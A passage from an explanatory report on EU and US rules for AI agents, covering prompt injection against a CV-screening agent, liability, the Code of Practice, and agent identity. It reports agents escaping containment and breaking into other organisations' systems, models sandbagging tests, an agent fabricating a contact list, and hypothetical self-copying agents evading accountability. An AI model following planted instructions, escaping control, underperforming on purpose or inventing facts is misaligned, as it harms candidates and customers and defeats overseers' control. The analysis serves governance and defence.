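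Suppose the firm removes the agent's power to send rejections. A separate program sends them, but only after a recruiter has read the 40 rejected CVs closest to the cut-off and a random 20 of the other 320. If all 40 strong candidates are among those 320, the random sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one. If the recruiter then notices the error and has the ranking redone, the average number of people wrongly rejected falls to about one a year.

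The firm could also have the agent score each CV in a separate session, so that text in one CV can't affect another candidate's score. A successful attacker could then take at most one interview place.

| Design | Chance of at least one successful attack a year | Strong candidates wrongly rejected a year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends rejections itself | 33% | 16 |
| A recruiter checks a sample before a separate program sends them | 33% | 1 |
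| The agent also scores each CV separately | 33% | At most 0.4 |

Article 15(5) requires security measures to be appropriate to the risks, and the Act defines risk by severity as well as probability. This gives a reason to distinguish between these designs even though their attack success rates are the same. Separate scoring combined with the recruiter's check has the best claim to be appropriate.

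Limiting the damage isn't enough, though, because paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's outputs. A manipulated ranking is an altered output even if nobody sends an email. If adding a second model that only extracts facts from CVs would cheaply reduce the 2% rate, a firm without one would struggle to show that its security is appropriate.

### Why access limits belong outside the model

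The software firm could try to stop the agent from sending rejections by telling it not to, or by giving it a login that doesn't have permission to send email. Nannini and colleagues argue for the second approach, which they call privilege minimisation outside the generative model. They reason that any standard implementing Article 15's cybersecurity duty for systems with tools must address how the system's architecture controls access. They also report that a working draft of prEN 18282 used as an example an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them.

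A limit enforced outside the model is easier to prove. The firm can try to send an email with the agent's login, confirm that the email system blocks it, and include the result in its conformity assessment. If the firm relied on an instruction to the model instead, even a long run of failed attacks wouldn't prove that the limit always holds. A model update could also change how well the agent follows the instruction, but it wouldn't change the email system's permissions.

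The firm also has to look for indirect ways the agent could send rejections. Suppose the separate email program takes its list from a database in which recruiters mark rejections as approved. If the agent can edit the approval field, it can still trigger rejections without access to the email program.

Access limits can't protect the ranking itself, because the agent has to be able to give high scores. No permission setting can distinguish a deserved high score from one that a hidden instruction produced. To protect the ranking, the firm needs to extract facts separately and test the agent with manipulated CVs.

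### Gaps in the law

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) attributes some of the difficulty in applying these rules to their drafting. One problem is that paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". The first allows a provider to stop at a reasonable level, but the second could require it to do everything it can.

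The mismatch also produces odd results when an accident resembles an attack. Suppose a candidate for an IT job at the hotel chain, who tests AI systems for a living, quotes a prompt injection in her CV as an example of her work. If the agent obeys it, this is an error under paragraph 4, which requires the agent to be as resilient as possible. If another candidate hides the same sentence in his CV to manipulate the agent, paragraph 5 applies and requires only appropriate measures. It would make little sense to require stronger protection against the honest candidate's CV than against the deliberate attack. A court could narrow the gap through Article 8, which requires providers to meet the high-risk requirements in light of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

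Nolte and colleagues also criticise the Act for leaving important terms undefined. Article 3 does not define robustness or cybersecurity. The draft standard fills part of this gap by adapting a definition of cybersecurity from the Act's recitals, which explain the law but don't impose duties.

Another gap is that paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, such as staff training and checks by employees, as well as technical ones, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. In the CV example, most of the reduction in harm comes from an organisational measure, the recruiter's sample. The firm should still be able to rely on that measure, because the general duty requires resilience without restricting how a provider achieves it. The scope of prEN 18282 seems to support this reading, since it covers both organisational and technical solutions.

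For agents, the gap that matters most in practice is between the duties on systems and those on models. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure both robustness and cybersecurity. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. As Nolte and colleagues point out, it requires an adequate level of cybersecurity but not robustness. Article 55 imposes neither duty on developers of less capable general-purpose models.

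The software firm is therefore responsible for weaknesses in a model that it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. Article 55's cybersecurity duty may not help the firm much. The Act's recitals explain that duty largely in terms of threats to the model itself, such as theft, leaks and unauthorised access, although they also mention the circumvention of safety measures. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, but its purpose is to find systemic risks, which are far larger in scale than one undeserved interview.

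The firm's best remedy is its written agreement with the model developer under Article 25, which it could use to obtain injection test results for each new version of the model. The European Union's July 2026 amendment exempts free and open-source components from needing such an agreement, but it does not exempt general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open model may therefore still need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with, which could be hard to get.

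### The draft cybersecurity standard

prEN 18282 is meant to turn paragraph 5 into specifications that engineers can follow. A provider would describe the circumstances in which its system operates, identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, and choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The draft also covers testing, including what testers should assume an attacker knows.

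CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in the draft that providers can't eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is realistic for prompt injection, which no known defence fully prevents, but the rule's value will depend on how critically authorities read the justifications.

The draft's coverage of language models seems limited. It devotes about eleven pages to measures against the attacks listed in Article 15 and about one page to threats specific to generative models. Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that recent research on attacks against agents had come too late for the working drafts. The May draft's definition of indirect prompt injection helps, but agent providers will probably need more detailed guidance from other sources.

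A note in the draft also describes cybersecurity risk in terms of harm to an organisation. A firm that followed only this note might protect the hotel chain's data and overlook harm to the rejected candidates. The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the firm should consider both kinds of harm.

National standards bodies have been reviewing the draft since 7 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The German public could comment until 15 July, according to the national standards body DIN (2026). As with the risk management standard, comments from the review may not be addressed until the next version, which CEN and CENELEC plan to start preparing immediately after publication.

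After publication, the European Commission must check the standard against the Act before the presumption of compliance can begin. The first standard to complete this process, on quality management, gives a rough idea of the timing. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two bodies approved it in June 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable from 14 October, after the Commission's decision. If prEN 18282 came out in January 2027 and took a similar four months, providers could rely on it from about May, some seven months before the duties start.

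### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It applies whether or not a product is high-risk under the AI Act, so it could apply to the shop's refund agent, which Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't cover. Its main requirements start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment agents start.

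Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends partly on how the firm supplies it. If the hotel chain installs the recruitment agent on its own computers, the agent is a product with digital elements, the category the Act regulates. If recruiters use it only through a web browser and everything runs on the firm's servers, it is probably a service outside the Act. If the firm supplies an app that depends on those servers, the Act generally covers them too, provided the firm is responsible for the software on them. Nannini and colleagues don't list the Act among the laws that apply to a typical recruitment agent, but they do list it for coding agents whose code goes into connected products.

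Manufacturers must base the product's security on a risk assessment, protect it against unauthorised access, limit the points where it can be attacked and reduce the effects of incidents. They must also fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. These duties suit agents well because limiting what a hijacked agent can do reduces the effects of an incident.

Manufacturers must not supply a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement is hard to apply to agents because every current language model is known to be susceptible to prompt injection. A literal reading could keep any agent that reads outside text off the market. A more workable reading would treat a specific attack that reliably works on the product as a known vulnerability, and the general weakness as a risk to reduce. The requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk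 assessment, which supports the second reading.

Legislators have tried to spare companies from proving the same thing twice. Under the recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, its formal statement that the product complies, covers the Article 15 requirements. The risk assessment must also consider threats to the AI system itself, so a firm that had secured its servers and passwords but never tested the agent with manipulated CVs shouldn't be able to rely on this rule.

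The July 2026 amendment added the rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3), and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* gives 2 August 2026 as the date it began to apply. According to the amendment's recitals, the aim was to make the existing link more visible without changing it. The rule will have little practical effect on recruitment agents until December 2027. It covers only cybersecurity, so the software firm must show separately that its agent is accurate and robust.

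### Compensation for security defects

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are enforced mainly by authorities. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, instead lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to earlier products.

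The directive would do little to help a candidate who lost an interview because of someone else's hidden instruction. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't give rise to a claim by themselves. The candidate would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination or data protection law.

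Product liability matters more for an agent that someone uses at home. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes a personal AI assistant to delete a family's photographs. A court deciding whether the assistant was defective would consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, including relevant cybersecurity requirements. The attacker's part in the loss wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the family. The manufacturer could also be liable if the weakness appeared after the sale and it had failed to supply a necessary security update. The developer of the underlying model could be liable too, if the model was a defective component.

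The family would still have to show that the assistant was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove that, since no agent resists every attack. The family's best argument would probably be that the assistant could permanently delete thousands of files without asking. If the assistant breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage, the court would presume that it was defective, although the manufacturer could rebut the presumption. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help such a claim.

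In most countries, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is unlikely to succeed for prompt injection in general, because researchers and companies have documented the problem for years. It might be more plausible for an entirely new kind of attack.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt. If a country is late, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. A firm that sells an agent across the EU should therefore check each country's law, including whether it allows the defence for undiscoverable defects, which member states can restrict.

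## The EU Code of Practice and the duties of model developers

The software firm that sells the recruitment agent did not train the model inside it. If the model follows planted instructions too readily, the firm can work around the weakness but can't remove it. The developer can retrain the model, and until it does, every company that builds on the model inherits the weakness. This is a good reason for the AI Act to give model developers their own duties, even when another company builds the agent. The European Commission also says that companies further down the chain can't meet their own obligations unless developers help them understand the model.

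These duties have applied since August 2025, long before the high-risk duties for the agent itself take effect. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Those models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest hijacking rate in the 2025 competition.

### Which models fall into the systemic-risk category

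Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models in general, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in that category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 calculations, or floating-point operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need:

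6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The European Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission states that such factors can be decisive for the models underlying agents. For example, a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing could qualify because of its performance as an agent if it can break into company networks with almost no human help. Tool use alone shouldn't be enough, because even modest models can now call tools.

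The threshold may also cover too many models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission update the threshold or also consider capabilities. Capabilities are harder to measure than computing power, but they indicate more directly how dangerous a model is.

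### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. Developers must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is meant to explain how to meet these duties, which Article 55 doesn't do.

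### The safety chapter's risk cycle

The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. According to the Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose AI models, while the third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the third chapter in full. A developer that signs it commits to a full risk assessment before releasing a model and lighter checks throughout the model's life. The chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, but developers should consider the software that others could foreseeably add.

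The cycle starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities that can create systemic risk, including autonomous operation and long-term planning. Appendix 1.3.3 lists circumstances that can also create it, including access to tools, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. The same model can therefore pose more risk when it runs unattended overnight than when it only answers questions.

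The developer then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. Appendix 3.2 is the most useful passage for agents because it requires tests to match the model's expected use, with equivalent tools and surrounding software. If customers will run a model in a loop with a web browser, testing it only on written questions isn't adequate. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators must normally run tests too, and the European Commission planned a 2026 workshop on how qualified and independent they should be.

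Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and adds a safety margin. For cyberattacks, an invented set might look like this:

1. The model completes an attack only with step-by-step help from an expert.
2. It breaks into a poorly defended network on its own.
3. It breaks into a well-defended network on its own.

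If the model reaches the second tier but narrowly misses the third, a cautious developer would apply the third tier's safeguards, because a customer's better tools might enable the model to reach it. The passages on agents that the Commission lists do not cover this decision. The developer chooses and justifies the tiers itself, much as companies do under Singapore's framework. However, it must show its reasoning to a regulator, and it must not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable.

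The developer reduces the risks with safeguards that hold up under attack. Measure 5.1 lists examples, including "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" (point 7), such as model identification, special communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. These could help other companies recognise an agent or trace a failure, but a developer can comply without them if its other safeguards are adequate. Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems. An agent that leaves a test to attack another company without copying itself is a different problem, which the developer has to address as a loss-of-control or cyberattack risk.

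Finally, the developer documents its work in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and what the developer has assumed about how others will build the model into systems. The developer must update the report if new tools or uses materially undermine the conclusion. It must generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

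### What the agent's builder receives

The Code gives the software firm no right to the Model Report. The developer publishes a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive details.

Article 53 of the AI Act entitles companies that intend to build on a general-purpose AI model to information about it. Signatories to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to documenting the model for these companies. Annex XII of the Act requires the information to include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, how it interacts with outside software, and the maximum size of its inputs. The information must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

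The Act lists evaluation and adversarial testing results in Annex XI, which covers documentation for the authorities, but not in Annex XII. The firm could therefore learn how long a CV the model can read, but not how often a hidden instruction in a CV succeeds. It could argue that susceptibility to such instructions is a limitation the developer must explain, but its Article 25 agreement with the developer is a safer way to get the test results.

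Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These companies can use it if a developer won't provide what the Act requires.

### What neither company can test alone

Suppose the software firm offers 12 optional tools with its agent, and each hotel chain chooses which to switch on. That allows 4,096 combinations, even before anyone sets permissions. The model developer may have finished its tests months before the firm wrote those tools. The developer can test the model in a typical recruitment set-up, but not in every one that customers will create. The Safety and Security chapter allows for this limit by requiring developers to document how others integrate a model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

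The software firm can test its own tools but knows less about the model than the developer does. The chapter gives the developer's evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. A firm that buys the finished model normally has neither kind of access. If the agent passes every test, the firm can't easily tell whether the model is reliable or recognised that it was being tested.

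Permissions add a risk that both the developer and the firm may miss. Suppose one tool reads stored CVs and another sends calendar invitations. The developer never sees either tool, and the firm tests them together with a login that can invite only hotel staff. The hotel chain later lets the agent invite outsiders so that it can book interviews directly. A hijacked agent could now attach other candidates' CVs to an invitation and send it to a stranger, which the login used in testing would not have allowed.

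The developer could supply attacks it knows are effective, the firm could run them with its own tools, and the chain could repeat a short set of them whenever it changes permissions. Neither the Act nor the Code sets out such a joint test, so the companies would have to agree on it by contract.

### The Future Society's division of duties, and its critics

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, analysed how to divide these duties in its report *Ahead of the Curve*. *Ahead of the Curve* mainly argues that the Act's rules for models and for systems can both apply to one agent, so every company in the chain has some responsibility. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft report, Staes-Polet said that each company's share should depend on its expertise, resources and information. To identify risks, for example, the developer maps the general ways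 harm could arise, the agent's provider works out specific scenarios, and the deployer might only fill in a form. Developers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

This division works well for a weakness in the model, such as a tendency to follow planted text, but less well when harm comes from a combination of tools. The hotel chain's form would need a question about the one permission that turned out to matter, and the people who wrote the form may not have thought to include one.

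Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society have since pointed out gaps in the Code. They find it unclear how far ahead a developer must look when it considers "foreseeable" uses of its model in agents. They also note that the Code recognises risks from interactions between agents but offers no guidance on reducing them and leaves open whether model developers are responsible for them. In one such interaction, a purchasing agent and a sales agent might push a price steadily upwards even though each offer looks reasonable.

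Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools, because interactions between agents create new risks there. They are right that this is the place to detect a bad combination of tools or permissions. But whoever runs that software can't retrain the model, so more duties at this layer should supplement the developer's duties rather than replace them.

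### Who signed the Code and what signing changes

The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A year later, most of the companies with systemic-risk duties had signed and were implementing the Code, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

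Signing the Code brings no presumption of compliance, but it gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Code's objectives (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). A developer that doesn't sign keeps more freedom, for instance to argue that it doesn't need outside evaluators, but it may have to explain more when the AI Office asks questions.

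### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August, soon after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. A company can be fined just for ignoring a request.

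Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic then increased because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, who warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

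In November the Commission asked both companies for further information about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

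Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Act. The argument is strong for a model that nobody outside the company has used but weaker for one already on the market, and Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Signatories to the code have also accepted that they should manage risk before release, although a voluntary code can't extend the Act. The Commission partly avoids the dispute by asking what the companies have changed, since their current safety practices also affect models on the market.

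The Future Society and other groups want the Commission to take stronger measures if necessary, including evaluating models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. This reliance on self-declaration is the Code's main weakness, because a developer that sets its own tiers and runs most of its own tests can be wrong without anyone outside noticing.

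### State laws and the White House accord in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure than the EU rules do. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers only certain kinds of incident. Two that fit agents well are a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

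The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on this point, though only for catastrophic risks. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and its framework requirement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported that month, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

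| Rule | Status | Main duty for developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Follow the risk cycle and report to the AI Office | None of its own |
| SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
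| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | None |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million, far more than a fine in California. The state laws also let developers decide how much risk to accept, and they don't give regulators the AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn. But they help the software firm by letting it read a developer's published framework before choosing a model, whereas the developer's fuller report to the AI Office may stay confidential.

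## Shared accounts and the NIST project on agent identity

The duties of model developers don't help a company that needs to know which of its own agents did something. Suppose the online shop now runs three: the refund agent, an accounts agent that reconciles payments, and a clean-up agent that merges duplicate customer records. To save time, the shop has given all three the same *service account*, a login intended for software instead of a person. Two employees, Marta and Jonas, can assign tasks to any of the agents. One afternoon a customer's record disappears, and the log contains these entries:

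| Time | Account | Action | Customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | shop-agents | Read | 4471 |
| 14:02:13 | shop-agents | Read | 4471 |
| 14:02:19 | shop-agents | Edit | 4471 |
| 14:02:26 | shop-agents | Delete | 4471 |

All three agents were running, so the entries might come from any or all of them. Either employee could have given any agent the task that led to the deletion, which makes six combinations. The refund agent also answers customers' emails without an employee's request, so an instruction planted in an email could have caused the deletion. Someone who had copied the account's password could also have deleted the data without using an agent.

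If each harness's history was saved, the shop can search it. If only the clean-up agent's history contains a deletion at 14:02, that agent probably made the deletion, but the shop still has to find out who gave it the task. Meanwhile, the shop can't cut off the agent's access without disabling the shared account, which would also stop refunds.

A log can be even more misleading when an agent uses an employee's login. If the clean-up agent runs on Marta's laptop under her account, the log shows that Marta deleted the record, even if the agent did it. If she deleted it by hand, she can blame the agent, and the log can't be used to disprove her claim. Such a log lacks what security engineers call *non-repudiation*, which means that people can't credibly deny what they did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that an agent with a user's local account can impersonate that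 user and has broad access. The same problem arises outside the company when a shopping agent uses its customer's account on a retailer's website.

### How companies lose track of who is behind an agent

Reid and colleagues distinguish *causal attribution*, finding the agent that caused an outcome, from *principal attribution*, finding who authorised the agent's action. The shop's log is not enough to do either. Reid and colleagues describe three ways principal attribution can fail inside an organisation even when an investigator knows which agent acted.

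An agent with *shared credentials* acts through an account that several principals use or that belongs to nobody in particular. Even if the harness histories show that the clean-up agent deleted the record, nobody can tell from the shared account whether the agent was working for Marta or Jonas.

An agent that serves several people can cause the same problem even if it has its own account. If Marta and Jonas both send it requests and the shop doesn't record who requested each task, the log shows only that the clean-up agent acted. Asking the agent afterwards who requested a task is a poor substitute for a record. Reid and colleagues explain that most models learn from conversations with one user at a time and can't reliably track which information belongs to whom. They cite work by Mireshghallah and others in which agents leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests of summarising meetings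 between several people, despite explicit privacy instructions.

The third failure is a *gap in the identity system*, where nothing links the agent to an accountable person. The log might show "agent-0382", which an employee set up before leaving the company. The shop would know which agent acted but not who was supposed to supervise it.

Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist to close all three gaps. That is convincing for a small company with three agents, which can give each one an account and an owner and record who requests each task. But these measures don't solve causal attribution, as an example from their report shows. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file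 as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it. Each agent had its own computer and email account, so it was clear which agent did what, but it is still unclear how to divide the blame between the agent that invented the list and the one that created the file.

### What counts as one agent

The shop can give every agent its own identity only if it knows what counts as one agent. On a busy day, the refund agent might run as 20 copies, each handling a different email and able to start sub-agents. The shop could count everything running on the same version of a *model* as one agent. It could count by *configuration* (a model with a particular set of instructions, tools and permissions), which would make the 20 copies one agent. It could also count each *running instance* separately, or count *accounts*, as it does now in its log.

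Each way of counting suits a different job. If a model update makes agents misread dates, the shop has to find everything that uses that model. If the refund instructions are wrong, it has to correct the configuration. To cut off access, it has to disable an account. To explain a single deletion, it has to identify the instance, because only that instance received a particular task and read particular emails. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend identifiers that distinguish between instances.

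The instance is the best unit to record, since the shop can look up the model, configuration and account from it but can't identify the instance from them. If each of the shop's 1,000 monthly refund requests gets its own instance, and each instance starts three sub-agents, the shop creates 4,000 identifiers a month, which any database can handle. The shop does need a rule for what counts as a new instance in unclear cases, such as when a harness switches to a cheaper model halfway through a task or restarts from a saved history after a crash.

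*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying an agent by four things together: a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a record of the person who delegated authority to it. Two copies of the refund agent have the same model and may behave almost identically, so the fingerprint and behaviour record can't reliably tell them apart. The key can, but each new instance needs its own, because if someone copies the key along with the agent, both copies produce valid signatures. The fingerprint and behaviour record are more useful for detecting that someone has secretly replaced an approved model with a malicious one.

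### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the problem as one of legal responsibility. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a phone user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

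They argue that the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with such cases. *Thin identity* ties each action by an AI to a human principal. *Thick identity* distinguishes each AI as a lasting unit with its own coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the AI itself. They think thin identity won't be enough, because agents will increasingly make decisions that no person has considered, and holding the owner liable won't always change what the agent does.

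The proposed solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. Its human owner gives a digital certificate to a managing AI, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate, which links it to the owner. The A-corp also holds money and computing power that its AIs need to pursue their goals. The AIs would therefore have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would behave as coherent units.

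The certificate would be useful for contracts and payments, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. It would be less useful against the harm in the opening story. A router with a default password doesn't check for a certificate, so the agents could have connected without leaving any link to an owner. The law would also have to require an earlier check, for example by allowing computing providers to serve only registered A-corps. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough.

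The argument for thick identity is more speculative. It depends on AIs that keep the same goals over time and care about losing resources. That description poorly fits a refund agent that sends an email and then stops running. Competition would also favour A-corps with coherent goals, whether or not they were harmless. An A-corp that profited from fraud and was rarely caught could outlast an honest competitor.

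To investigate its deleted record, the shop needs thin identity, not an A-corp. Thin identity requires the shop to tell its agents apart, or it might blame Jonas for a task that Marta assigned. Telling them apart is much easier than deciding whether eighteen copies of an agent share the same goals.

### What NIST has proposed so far

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026. Twelve days later, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative's guidelines will be voluntary, so National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is premature in describing the launch as the moment when agent risk becomes a compliance obligation. However, courts and customers may eventually treat the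 guidelines as a measure of reasonable care.

The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how a company can apply least privilege when it can't predict what the agent will need to do. It also outlines a direction in which access systems would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and record actions under the agent's own identity.

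NIST was more specific in the August post, which recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it. The post also warns against access keys that last for months, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that exists for only a few minutes should have credentials that expire as quickly. Reid and colleagues add that software should check an agent's permission at every privileged action, not only when the task begins.

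Booth and colleagues are considering several existing standards for the project:

- *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) gives agents a consistent way to find and use outside tools and data.
- *OAuth* issues tokens that allow software limited access to a service, so that a user doesn't have to hand over a password.
- *OpenID Connect* adds information to OAuth about who has signed in.
- *SPIFFE* gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SPIRE is software that puts it into practice.
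- *SCIM* automatically creates, updates and removes accounts across different systems.
- *Next Generation Access Control* (NGAC) bases permissions on attributes of the user and the data, and can update them when something happens.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. But in mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the agent project as soliciting comments. A summary of the responses was available, but a draft project description was yet to come. NIST eventually plans to publish a practice guide based on systems it has built in its laboratory from commercial products.

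### The same log with separate identities

The shop doesn't have to wait for the guide, because it can already combine these standards. A task for the clean-up agent might then work as follows:

1. The shop registers the clean-up agent and names Marta's manager as its owner.
2. Marta signs in and asks the agent to merge duplicate records. The harness starts a new instance, which receives its own identifier and key.
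3. The shop's access system issues a token that names both Marta and the instance. The token allows the instance to read, merge and delete customer records, and expires after 15 minutes.
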